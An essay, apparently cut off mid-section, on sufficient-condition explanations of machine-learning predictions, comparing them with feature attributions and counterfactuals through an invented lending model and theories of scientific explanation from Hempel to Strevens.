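# Sufficient conditions as explanations of individual machine-learning predictions, and what they cost users

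## The proposal: explain a prediction by what was enough to produce it

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns recorded facts about a case into an output, using a rule that a training procedure has fitted to past cases. Each fact, such as an applicant's income, a word in a film review or a patch of an image, is called a feature. The output is called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as with the label "beagle" on a photograph or a lender's "refuse". Modern models often combine features in ways that even their developers cannot follow, and explainable AI is the field that tries to give people reasons for what such models do. Much of its work concerns local explanations, which explain a single prediction rather than the whole model.

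One way to explain a single prediction is to name a sufficient condition, meaning a few facts about the case that lead to the prediction, always or with a stated probability, whatever the other features are. The best-known version is *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). In one of its examples, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative almost always labels a review positive if it contains the words "not" and "bad". A reader who knows this can predict the label of the next such review without knowing anything else about the model. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a similar explanation, the smallest sets of features whose observed values suffice for the decision even when every other value is missing. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) applies the idea to language models that answer questions from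 retrieved documents. It defines a "retention rule" as a set of sources that guarantees a certain kind of answer whenever the model receives them, whichever other sources are retrieved.

### Three answers to "why this prediction?"

Sufficient conditions have two main alternatives, of which feature attribution is the more familiar. It gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced an attribution method called LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME explains the diagnosis with a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count for flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. SHAP,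 introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), takes its weights from game theory. It treats the features as players who jointly produce the prediction, and credits each with its average contribution across all the groups it could have joined.

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the case that would alter the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They look for the smallest change that produces the desired result, though they allow that several different changes may help a person more than the smallest one.

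A counterfactual identifies changes that would flip the prediction, whereas a sufficient condition identifies facts that keep it the same while everything else varies. A sufficient condition therefore supports "even if" statements (even if your savings had been ample, the model would have refused you). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that sufficient conditions are related to semi-factual explanations, which look for altered cases that leave the prediction unchanged. Ribeiro and his co-authors call their sufficient conditions anchors. Unlike an attribution, an anchor is a rule without weights, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats anchors as a boundary case in its taxonomy, though it observes that researchers widely use them as a baseline against attribution methods.

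All of these leave out most of a full account, which would describe everything that contributed to the prediction, or how the model computes it. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in the LIME paper that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Wachter and colleagues point out that such a description may involve millions of interlocking variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a usable way. Specialists have difficulty too. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind its language model's response to a prompt of only tens of words, and that their method captured a fraction of the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of reverse engineering, still lists the time and resources needed for large models among the approach's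 main limitations.

### A lending model with four features

The comparisons from here on use an invented example. A lender's model has four yes/no features: past default, low income, low savings and long employment. It refuses applicants who have a past default, or who have both low income and low savings, and approves everyone else. Long employment has no effect. The model refuses an applicant who has all four features. The lender could explain the refusal in any of these ways.

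| Kind of answer | What the lender could write to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Your past default contributed most to the refusal. Your low income and your low savings contributed less, in equal parts. Your long employment contributed nothing. |
| Counterfactual explanation | If you had no past default and your income were not low, the model would have approved your application. |
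| Sufficient condition | You have a past default, and the model refuses everyone who has one. |
| Full account | The model refuses anyone with a past default, and anyone whose income and savings are both low. You meet both descriptions. Length of employment makes no difference. |

Every answer in the table is correct, but the first three could each have been different. Another attribution method might divide the shares differently. The counterfactual could have used savings instead of income, but it could not have been shorter, because the applicant meets two separate grounds for refusal and no single change removes both. The lender could also have cited low income and low savings as the sufficient condition, since together they are enough for a refusal, but citing the past default is shorter.

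The full account of a model this small takes three sentences, so there would be little reason to give the applicant anything less. The example is small so that a reader can check each answer against the rule. The argument for sufficient conditions applies to models for which nobody can write the bottom row.

### The argument and who makes it

The general proposal is that someone who asks why a model made a prediction should get a short sufficient condition instead of a full account. The argument for it starts from the view that the person wants to know what the model will do. In *Nothing Else Matters*, a workshop paper that preceded *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) treat whether people can predict a model's behaviour as the core question. They break it into how often people think they can predict the model, how often they are then right, and how much effort it takes. This criterion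 is still used, under the name simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to the reasons that language models give for their own outputs, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does the same with human users as well as automated judges.

This starting point suits some users better than others. A loan officer who sees forty applications a week has good reason to want to predict the model, but a refused applicant may not. Wachter and colleagues list three things an explanation could do for such an applicant: help them understand why they were refused, give them grounds to contest the decision, and show what they could change to get a different result. They do not list predicting how the model will treat other people, although that may help with the first two.

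A rule also shows which cases it covers, whereas a list of weights for one case does not show how far from that case the weights still hold. Ribeiro and colleagues show a LIME explanation in which "not" counts towards a positive label because the review contains "not bad". A user who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would get the label wrong. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so a user can tell when it gives no prediction. The applicant who learns that past default is enough for refusal can predict refusal for anyone else with a past default, but cannot use the rule to predict the outcome for anyone without one. This seems the most secure part of the argument, since it follows from the form of a rule and needs no experiment to support it.

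A rule also spares the user arithmetic. To apply a list of weights to a new case, the user has to add up the weights of the features that are present and judge whether the total is large enough, whereas applying a rule only requires checking whether its condition holds. This is an advantage over attributions but not over counterfactual explanations, which involve no sums either. Ribeiro and his co-authors were arguing against weighted lists, and their argument does not extend to every other kind of explanation.

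Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a sufficient condition takes less effort to use. This holds only if the condition is short, and they acknowledge exceptions. When a case lies close to the model's dividing line, almost any change flips the prediction, so the condition has to include nearly every fact about the case. They print one such anchor, for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which needs nine of the person's twelve recorded facts. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases. For ordinary cases, they support the claim about effort with the reasoning above and an experiment with 26 students.

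Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, make a different, mostly conceptual case for sufficiency. They call it "the main quantity of interest in most applications", and add that the outcome in question may be the original one or the alternative. In the lending example, having no past default and an adequate income is enough for approval, whatever the applicant's savings, so the counterfactual answer in the table also gives a sufficient condition for approval. Watson and his co-authors use this kind of translation to bring attributions, rules and counterfactuals into one mathematical framework, on which they build a search method called LENS. They note that explanations with many factors strain human memory, but they leave user studies to future work, so the claim that sufficient conditions save people effort comes from Ribeiro and his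 co-authors.

Watson and colleagues also don't think sufficiency alone can explain a prediction. They call necessity and sufficiency the building blocks of all successful explanations. They define the necessity of a condition as the share of cases with a given outcome in which the condition holds. A past default scores high on necessity if most refused applicants have one. It scores low if most are refused for low income and savings instead, although it remains just as sufficient for refusal. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, likewise warn that either kind of explanation alone may miss features that are important to a model.

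Research on how people explain things to one another gives the proposal some support. Ribeiro and colleagues remark in the workshop paper that people often account for their own choices by citing what made the rest irrelevant. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) finds that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event, and that they pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number. This is good evidence for leaving causes out of an explanation, but weaker evidence about which ones to keep. According to Miller, the philosopher Peter Lipton holds that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones, while James Woodward stresses the appeal of a cause that produces its effect without help from other causes.

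### What an explanation costs its user

"Costs less" can refer to the effort of reading and applying an explanation, any time the user spends waiting for a computer to produce it, or the cost of acting on it. The argument above concerns only effort, and each cost needs its own kind of evidence.

Measuring the effort an explanation takes requires testing how long people need to predict the model's output with the explanation in hand, how often they are right, and how demanding they find the task. Rule length is a common but indirect measure of effort, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it in their first version of the method. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications on measures that software can compute without human subjects, including measures of brevity. A good brevity score does not show that anyone found an explanation easier to use, and Dembinsky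 and his co-authors call evaluation with people the gold standard.

Effort is awkward to measure even in studies with human participants. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) recorded how long participants spent on each page of a study but did not treat this as a measure of mental load, because the time included entering ratings and participants could switch to another browser tab. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) instead asked 213 participants to report their workload on tasks involving an optimisation program, using a standard questionnaire called NASA-TLX. Explanations lowered the mental demand that participants reported, but there was no statistically significant difference between rules and the other formats. The tasks were quite different from loan decisions, so the result does not settle much here. It does show why rules should be compared with other explanations,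 since the proposal needs them to do better than those, and doing better than no explanation is much easier.

Waiting time is easier to measure, since it takes only a stopwatch and a description of the hardware. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their anchors took between a few seconds and a few minutes each, which may be tolerable for a letter to an applicant but too slow for a clerk with a queue. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports that, on one set of business records, the Anchors method delivered an explanation in reasonable time for only about one case in four. A short condition saves reading time but can take longer to compute, because the program must test many candidates, each against many altered copies of the case.

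Acting on an explanation is a burden for people who want a different outcome, and the burden varies from person to person. Watson and colleagues imagine a loan applicant, Anne, who learns that either higher savings or a college degree would secure her loan. She has just started a new job and could reach the savings target within a year, whereas a degree would mean giving up the job and taking on years of debt. A formula that measures only how far each feature has to move could easily rank these options in the wrong order. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 41 participants, who judged credit scenarios over two days. Their premise was that the effort a user sees in a change may differ from the effort its designer assumed. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds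 that some changes are impossible for people without the necessary resources. Evidence about the burden therefore has to come from the people affected, through what they report or what they go on to do. The applicant in the lending example cannot undo a past default, so the counterfactual answer in the table, though correct, gives that applicant nothing to act on.

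## How this standard differs from those of scientific explanation

Philosophers of science required explanations to give sufficient conditions long before anyone had to explain a machine-learning prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* traces the recent discussion to the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel stated most influentially, partly in a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim. In this model, explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law that the deduction needs ("nomological" means "concerning laws"). *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) illustrates this with a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. Magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close to the bearing, so the bearing moves.

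The lender's letter to the refused applicant has the same structure. The model refuses everyone with a past default, and this applicant has one, so the model refuses them. Both kinds of explanation must therefore be sufficient for the result they explain.

The demand for a law is harder to meet. As Páez recounts in *Axe the X in XAI*, Hempel required laws to have an "essentially general form", which rules out statements about particular things. The lender's rule is about one model, which the lender could replace next week. But like a law, the rule covers new cases. It tells us how the model would treat the next applicant, and even people who will never apply. By contrast, "Everyone in this room is over thirty" may be true, but it gives no reason to expect that the next person through the door will be over thirty. The lender's rule may therefore be lawlike enough to explain what one model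 does.

### The flagpole and the hexed salt

Critics soon found arguments that met Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions but explained nothing. In the best-known example, one can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the other way round, but deductions in both directions meet the conditions of the deductive model.

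Local explanations mostly avoid this problem, because they cite inputs and the model computes its output from those inputs. If the lender's model refuses someone with a good income, we can deduce that the person has a past default, but no method of local explanation would explain the default by the refusal. Explaining outputs by inputs still needs some justification, since a model is a mathematical function and an equation has no order in time. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, holds that machine-learning systems are abstract objects, so strictly speaking nothing inside them causes anything. Buijsman bases the direction of explanation on the physical computers that run them, where someone enters an input and then gets an output.

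The flagpole problem also arises when a reader mistakes an explanation of the prediction for an explanation of the thing predicted. If a program estimates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of a shadow explains the program's estimate but not the height of the pole. Similarly, a prescription for insulin might be enough for a medical model to predict diabetes, but nobody has diabetes because of the prescription. Readers can't tell from a sufficient condition alone whether it also explains the thing predicted.

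The second counterexample concerns relevance. Someone waves their hands over a teaspoon of salt to "hex" it, then drops it into water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so this salt dissolves. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the hexing is irrelevant. The lender could make the same mistake by writing that the model refuses everyone who has both a past default and long employment. That is true, and the two facts are sufficient for the refusal, but the long employment is irrelevant. An exact sufficient reason cannot contain an irrelevant fact, because by definition removing any fact from it would make it insufficient. Minimality therefore rules out this kind of counterexample, at least where the irrelevant fact is a separate item on the list.

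Minimality would not remove the hexing from an explanation if the model had learned to rely on it. Suppose that all the salt that dissolved in the training data was hexed, and that the model now predicts "dissolves" only for hexed salt. A minimal sufficient condition would then have to mention the hexing, and should, because it describes what the model uses. Minimality removes facts that make no difference to the model's prediction, and these are not always the facts that make no difference in the world.

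### Causes, texts and what-if questions

In the 1965 paper *Causes and Conditions*, J. L. Mackie tried to explain what people mean when they pick out one cause of an event. In his example, a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit wasn't sufficient on its own, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. The three conditions were sufficient together, but the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. The whole set was not necessary, because a lit stove could also have burned the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

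In the lending model, low income is an INUS condition for refusal. It is not sufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, low income and low savings. The pair itself is not necessary, because a past default is also sufficient for refusal. People who say "the short circuit caused the fire" leave out the other conditions because their listeners know that houses contain things that burn. A loan applicant has no such background knowledge of a model, which is a reason to list all the conditions in the set, as a sufficient-condition explanation does.

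Mackie also required that no other sufficient set be present on the occasion. The applicant in our example meets two separate grounds for refusal, so under Mackie's conditions neither ground caused the refusal. A method that looks for sufficient conditions accepts either. This seems more helpful for a letter to an applicant, who would learn little from being told that nothing in particular caused the refusal. However, a sufficient condition may include a fact whose removal would not have changed the decision.

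Peter Railton took a more permissive view of completeness in a 1981 paper. He imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that sets out everything relevant to why an event happened, including the laws and the chain of causes. Nobody writes such texts, but an ordinary explanation is good to the extent that it gives information about what the ideal text contains. By this standard, the short letter to the applicant is a real explanation because it gives a correct part of the full account.

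For a neural network (a model built from many simple connected units, with a numerical weight on each connection), much of the ideal text exists. The developer has a file with every weight and could print every step of the arithmetic, but few people would learn anything from the printout. Railton's account therefore allows short explanations, but it doesn't specify which part of the text to provide, and producing a local explanation consists entirely of making that choice.

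James Woodward's theory, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is the hardest for sufficient conditions to satisfy. Woodward holds that an explanation must answer a question about what would have happened if things had been different. It needs a generalisation that gives the right result for the actual case and the right, different result for at least one change to the explaining facts. "The model refuses everyone who has a past default" covers the actual case but gives no result for people without a default, so it doesn't identify a change that would produce a different result.

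An applicant can easily miss what the letter leaves out. The lender would send the same sentence to a second applicant who has a past default and a good income. Clearing the default would get the second applicant a loan but wouldn't help the first, and neither can tell this from the letter. The full account passes Woodward's test because it also covers what happens to people with no default. A counterfactual explanation that comes with the rule behind it passes too. A sufficient condition could pass only if the lender added something about the cases it leaves out.

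### Science also leaves things out

In Michael Strevens's theory, scientific explanations also omit unnecessary detail, so a preference for short explanations can't be what separates users of a model from scientists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Strevens begins with all the physical influences on an event and a set of premises that entails it. He then removes every premise that the entailment doesn't need, and replaces others with weaker ones that still suffice. If a rock shatters a window, the complete physics determines where each splinter lands. Someone who asks only why the window broke doesn't need those details, so the explanation leaves them out.

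Programs that compute sufficient reasons delete facts in much the same way, but Strevens also weakens premises. Suppose the lender records an applicant's income as £14,200. A program that can only keep or drop recorded values may have to keep "your income is £14,200", even though "your income is below £20,000" would guarantee the refusal just as well and tell the applicant more.

Strevens limits weakening by requiring what he calls cohesion. The claim "either a rock or a sonic boom struck the window" is weaker than either claim alone and still entails that the window broke, but Strevens rules it out because the two processes are too different physically to count as one cause. Similarly, the weakest condition that secures a refusal in the lending model is "you have a past default, or else low income and low savings." Sufficient reasons also exclude such disjunctions, but they do so because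 a sufficient reason is by form a list of facts that all hold.

Strevens's final derivation must mirror the causal influences that produced the event, so a reader can follow how the rock's impact broke the window. A sufficient condition, by contrast, gives only the starting facts and an assurance that they are enough. It omits the steps by which the model gets from those facts to its output, and no set of input facts, however large, would supply them.

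Philosophers who think an explanation should describe a mechanism, meaning organised parts that interact to produce a result, would object to this gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their case, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Carl Craver calls even the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of nerve impulses only a "mechanism sketch", because it described channels that open and close in the cell membrane but left out the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Others in the same tradition reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. But nearly all would agree that a statement that only links an input to an output describes no mechanism, and most sufficient conditions are statements of that sort.

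### Can a prediction have a scientific explanation?

Erasmus and his co-authors think that we already have scientific explanations of what neural networks do. They apply four established theories of explanation to networks. Two are Hempel's, a deductive theory and a statistical one in which the premises only make the event probable. The other two explain by tracing causal processes or by describing mechanisms. For a network that classifies medical images, the deductive explanation would list every weight and connection, the values of the input image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, which together entail the classification.

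Such a list would be enormous, but they deny that this matters. If a conclusion follows from one law and some facts, it also follows when a thousand smaller laws replace that law. The explanation is then harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They use "interpretation" only for the further step of turning an explanation into one that people understand better, which may cover only part of the process or only one case. In their terms, a short sufficient condition would be the product of interpretation. They would therefore not object to giving one to an applicant, but they would deny that the model was unexplained before.

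Páez rejects all four applications. Against the deductive one, he argues that the weights of an opaque network have no intelligible relation to its input features, that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, and that a list of weights lacks the generality of a law.

The first objection seems to concern understanding, and Erasmus and his co-authors already concede that complexity damages it. The second relies on the fact that many different sets of weights can fit the same training data equally well. That makes it hard to work out the weights from the data, but the lender's engineers can read them directly from the file. An outsider without access is in the position Páez describes, though more because of trade secrecy than because of any philosophical problem.

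His third objection is better. Hempel denied that a summary of finitely many particular facts could be a law, and a description of one trained network is a long list of such facts. Yet earlier in the same chapter, Páez says that models cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs and are in this respect "akin to a law of nature". Both descriptions are accurate, though a trained model is general only in its inputs. Its weights are particular facts about one network, and together they determine what the model does with every input it could receive.

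The causal theories fare worse. Páez points out that only numbers pass between the units of a network, so talk of one unit acting on another is an analogy. The computer's chips do act on one another physically, but the same program can run on different chips, and someone who asks why a loan was refused isn't asking about voltages. Buijsman agrees that causal language is out of place but keeps most of what made it useful. Woodward's what-if questions require only that the output could have been different if the input had been different. Engineers can answer those questions by running the model again on a changed input, whereas historians and geologists can seldom rerun the events they study.

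In earlier work, Buijsman required an explanation to rest on one generalisation that covers both the actual case and a case with a different output, so a single correct what-if answer is not enough. LORE, a method that gives a rule along with some separate counterfactuals, falls just short of this. For example, a user might learn from LORE that the model denies credit to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and that the model grants credit if the income is over 900, but the user could not tell what happens at 850.

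Buijsman also ranks explanations by depth. Other things being equal, a deeper explanation is more accurate, applies to more cases and uses more abstract terms. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also explains pecks at crimson cards. A broad explanation can even cover more than one model. One image classifier recognised tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers of the anglers holding them, because most training photographs of tench included fingers. The explanation that models rely on accidental patterns in their training data covers this case and many others, including hiring systems that reject women.

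A local sufficient condition does poorly by the standards of scientific explanation, and this is by design. "The photograph contains fingers" may be enough for the label "tench", but it applies to only one model and doesn't explain why the model came to work that way. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya raises a related difficulty for Erasmus and his co-authors. He concludes that neural networks are not explainable under the unificationist theory of explanation, which values accounts that bring many phenomena under a few patterns of argument. Anyone who holds that theory will place even less value on an explanation that covers only one loan refusal by one lender.

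### Three reasons to ask less

Several writers think that explanations for users don't have to meet scientific standards, though they disagree about why. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that people ask about a particular decision or a particular model, and that such questions require what philosophers call an everyday explanation. This kind of explanation need not appeal to scientific laws. At most, it has to give the causal relations between the variables in the model.

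They also warn about methods such as LIME, which fit a simple model to a small region of a complicated one. These simple models resemble scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which engineers use with confidence because they know that it fails at very high speeds and very small scales. A layperson who receives a local approximation doesn't know where it fails and may apply it everywhere. A sufficient condition is less prone to this problem because it specifies the cases it covers.

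Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts instead from the requirement that scientific explanations be true, and he thinks true explanations of opaque models are mostly out of reach. He also argues that doctors and parole officers, unlike science students, are not training to become experts, so explanations must suit what they already know. Whether people trust a model also depends partly on their goals and appetite for risk, which no explanation can determine. He concludes that researchers should aim at understanding and stop worrying about whether what they produce counts as "explanation".

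Páez supports the first point partly by claiming that many networks operate randomly. This is doubtful for the kind of model discussed here. Training usually involves chance, but a classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, unlike a chatbot that draws its words at random. Páez accepts in his later chapter that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". If so, we can make true statements about such a model, such as "the model refuses everyone who has a past default".

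Sufficient conditions also have difficulty meeting Páez's alternative standard. He adopts the idea that people understand something when they can use what they know about it, and one sign of this is that they can say what would happen if something changed. Woodward applies the same test to explanations, while Páez applies it to users. An applicant who knows only that a past default is enough for refusal can say what would happen only for changes that leave the default in place.

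In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends incomplete explanations by comparing them with the ones people give for their own decisions. We say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was remorseful, and we don't ask for an account of her neurons. Zerilli argues that when the aim is to assess whether an automated decision was justified, an explanation will often be good enough if it has roughly this structure of beliefs and aims and matches how the system behaves. He borrows the structure from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win.

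Zerilli's argument applies only to justification, and he allows that some situations call for a deeper explanation. Within that limit, it supports using sufficient conditions as explanations, because "you have a past default" looks like the kind of reason a loan officer might give, and the applicant can dispute whether it is a good one. The argument gives less support when the sufficient condition is a patch of pixels, because no one would offer that as a reason.

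A discovery could undermine one of these arguments without undermining the others. If researchers learned to give true and readable accounts of large networks, Páez would lose his main reason for dropping the requirement of truth. Mittelstadt and his co-authors could still reply that the applicant had asked an everyday question, and Zerilli could still reply that we don't demand such accounts from judges.

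### Leaving out and getting wrong

Scientists also use explanations they know are false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules never attract one another, yet it explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses them to answer critics who say that methods such as LIME offer only rationalizations, because the simple model they build works differently from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it.

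Fleisher replies that the same is true of the gas law. Idealizations help because they make a model simple enough to grasp, show what makes no difference to the result, and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME's weighted sums can do all of this. Mittelstadt and his co-authors had noticed the same likeness to scientific models but took it as a reason for doubt. Physicists know when the gas law fails, and Mittelstadt's complaint was that users of LIME don't know when its sums fail, so the disagreement with Fleisher is narrower than it looks.

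An exact sufficient condition doesn't need Fleisher's defence, because it leaves things out but contains nothing false. This also answers an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes as saying that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model perfectly would make the model redundant. Her argument works against explanations meant to imitate the model on every case. A sufficient condition covers only some cases, so it can be entirely correct and still not replace the model. A condition that holds only with high probability, however, can leave readers with a false belief. "The model labels nearly every such review positive" is true, but a reader may take "nearly every" to mean "every".

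Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that idealization can be legitimate and asks how we can tell when it is. The gas law is a successful idealization, but a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed because it simplified something that affected the answer. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farmers.

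Sullivan turns Strevens's procedure into a test, called elimination, for whether an explanation has distorted only what is irrelevant. If the explanation is right, removing any of the features it treats as irrelevant, singly or together, should not change the model's decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that checks this, and doubts that LIME and SHAP would pass reliably, because other researchers have designed models to make both methods miss the feature that matters most.

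An exact sufficient condition passes the elimination test by definition, provided that "removing" a feature means giving it some other permitted value. But passing may prove little, as the lending example shows. Suppose the lender explains the refusal by low income and low savings. The explanation treats the past default as irrelevant because the refusal stands without it, even though the default would have been enough by itself. When a case has two sufficient grounds, an explanation that treats one of them as irrelevant will still pass the test.

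Sullivan also separates the standards for idealization from those for explanation. Sufficiency is a standard for explanation, and Sullivan cites Watson and his co-authors for this ideal, on the ground that it may give users more useful explanations at a "lower cost". Whether an omission is harmless depends first on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to understand a refusal needs to hear about the default, while someone who wants to know what to do next has more use for a fact they can change. Sullivan also finds it odd that local explanations give up the model's general behaviour to describe one case, whereas idealization in the natural sciences usually gives up particular detail to reach something general.

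### When the person asking is a scientist

Some users of machine learning are scientists who care more about understanding proteins or diseases than about understanding a model. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) argues that explanation methods can help them, provided researchers make the results testable, as they would any scientific explanation. Its main example is scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and the British navy later gave every sailor a daily ration. The remedy then kept failing for more than a century. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper tubes and switching to West Indian limes all weakened it. Nobody could explain the failures until chemists identified vitamin C.

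"Lemons are enough to prevent scurvy" is a sufficient condition that proved reliable as long as the lemons were fresh. The navy could not foresee which changes would make the rule fail, because it did not mention vitamin C, the ingredient that prevents scurvy. A rule extracted from a model carries the same risk whenever someone uses it in circumstances that the supporting cases did not include.

Claims about a model and claims about the world need different evidence. The claim that a past default always leads to refusal is easy to test against the model, because one approved applicant with a past default refutes it. The claim that past defaults make people worse borrowers needs evidence about borrowers. Boge and Mosig distinguish research that explains how a model works from research that uses a model to learn about its subject. In one of their examples, physicists wanted to know whether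 a network had learned certain physical quantities from its training data. Adding the quantities to the data explicitly hardly improved performance, but removing all trace of them made it collapse. The physicists learned what the network was using, but not how it stored or computed it.

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, generalises the point by separating the immediate aim of an explanation from its ultimate one. The immediate aim may always be to make some aspect of a model clear to someone, but the ultimate aim depends on where people use the model. Boge cites a conference that asked its audience to choose between a human surgeon whose patients had a 15% chance of dying and an inscrutable robot with a 2% chance. All but one person chose the human. In medicine, the ultimate aim of explaining the robot might be to get patients to accept the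 safer operation. In hiring, it might be to establish who is answerable for a discriminatory rejection. In science, it is to understand the phenomena, and laws, mechanisms and breadth serve that aim.

Boge's distinction helps to sort the remaining differences. The lender's rule has a modest status because of the object it describes. A model is an artefact whose regularities last only as long as its owner leaves it alone, and no change in the user's purpose could turn them into laws of nature. The object does not account for the lack of a mechanism in the same way, because other researchers look for mechanisms in the same networks. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, and recommends the strategies of the life sciences for finding this out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of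 Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that it makes sense to ask how faithfully an explanation fits the model.

Generality and depth are likewise available to anyone willing to do the extra reading and research. Most applicants aren't, so their purpose explains most of what a short sufficient condition lacks, as well as how people should judge one. We can use Hempel's conditions to judge whether an argument explains the movement of a steel bearing without considering who is reading it, but not to decide whether the lender should cite the default or the low income and savings. Both are true, minimal and sufficient, and the better choice depends on what the applicant knows and means to do.

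Different people may therefore need different explanations of the same refusal. The applicant may be content to learn that the past default was enough for a refusal. An auditor who asks why the model treats defaults so severely will need to look at its training data. An economist who asks whether past defaulters are likely to default again will need evidence about borrowers, which no explanation of the model can provide.

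## Exact sufficiency: the facts that guarantee a prediction

"You have a past default, and the model refuses everyone who has one" is a claim about every applicant the model could ever receive. A computer can prove or refute it once we say exactly what it means. Describe a case as a list of values x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each of the model's n features, and write f(x) for the model's prediction. A set S of features is sufficient for that prediction if

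> for every possible input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(z) = f(x).

The set is a sufficient reason if it meets this condition and would stop meeting it if we removed any member. The second requirement excludes {past default, long employment} in the lending model.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced these sets as explanations of predictions and called them prime-implicant explanations. Their motivating examples included loan refusals. In logic, an implicant of a statement is a combination of facts that makes it true, and an implicant is prime if no smaller part of it also makes the statement true. Electrical engineers had already used prime implicants to simplify circuits, as *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) recounts. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva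 (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same sets through abduction, reasoning from an observation back to facts that would account for it, hence the name "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, preferred the name "sufficient reason" and worked out what follows when one decision has several.

Usage of "sufficient reason" still varies. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, apply the term to any sufficient set, although they acknowledge that Darwiche and Hirth required the set to be minimal.

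### Deleting facts one at a time

The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues gives a short procedure for finding a sufficient reason. It starts with all the facts about the case, which are always sufficient together because only the case itself agrees with all of them. It then removes each fact in turn and puts it back only if the remaining facts no longer guarantee the prediction. Here is one run for the applicant who has all four features in the lending model.

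| Fact to drop | Facts still fixed | Could the model now approve? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | Low income, low savings, long employment | No | Stays out |
| Low income | Low savings, long employment | Yes, with no default and a good income | Goes back |
| Low savings | Low income, long employment | Yes, with no default and good savings | Goes back |
| Long employment | Low income, low savings | No | Stays out |

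The run ends with {low income, low savings}. If the program instead tries dropping the past default last, it can first drop the income, the savings and the employment, because the default alone guarantees a refusal. It then has to keep the default, so the run ends with {past default}. The program drops the default only if it tries doing so before it tries dropping either the income or the savings, so a random order would produce {past default} two times in three.

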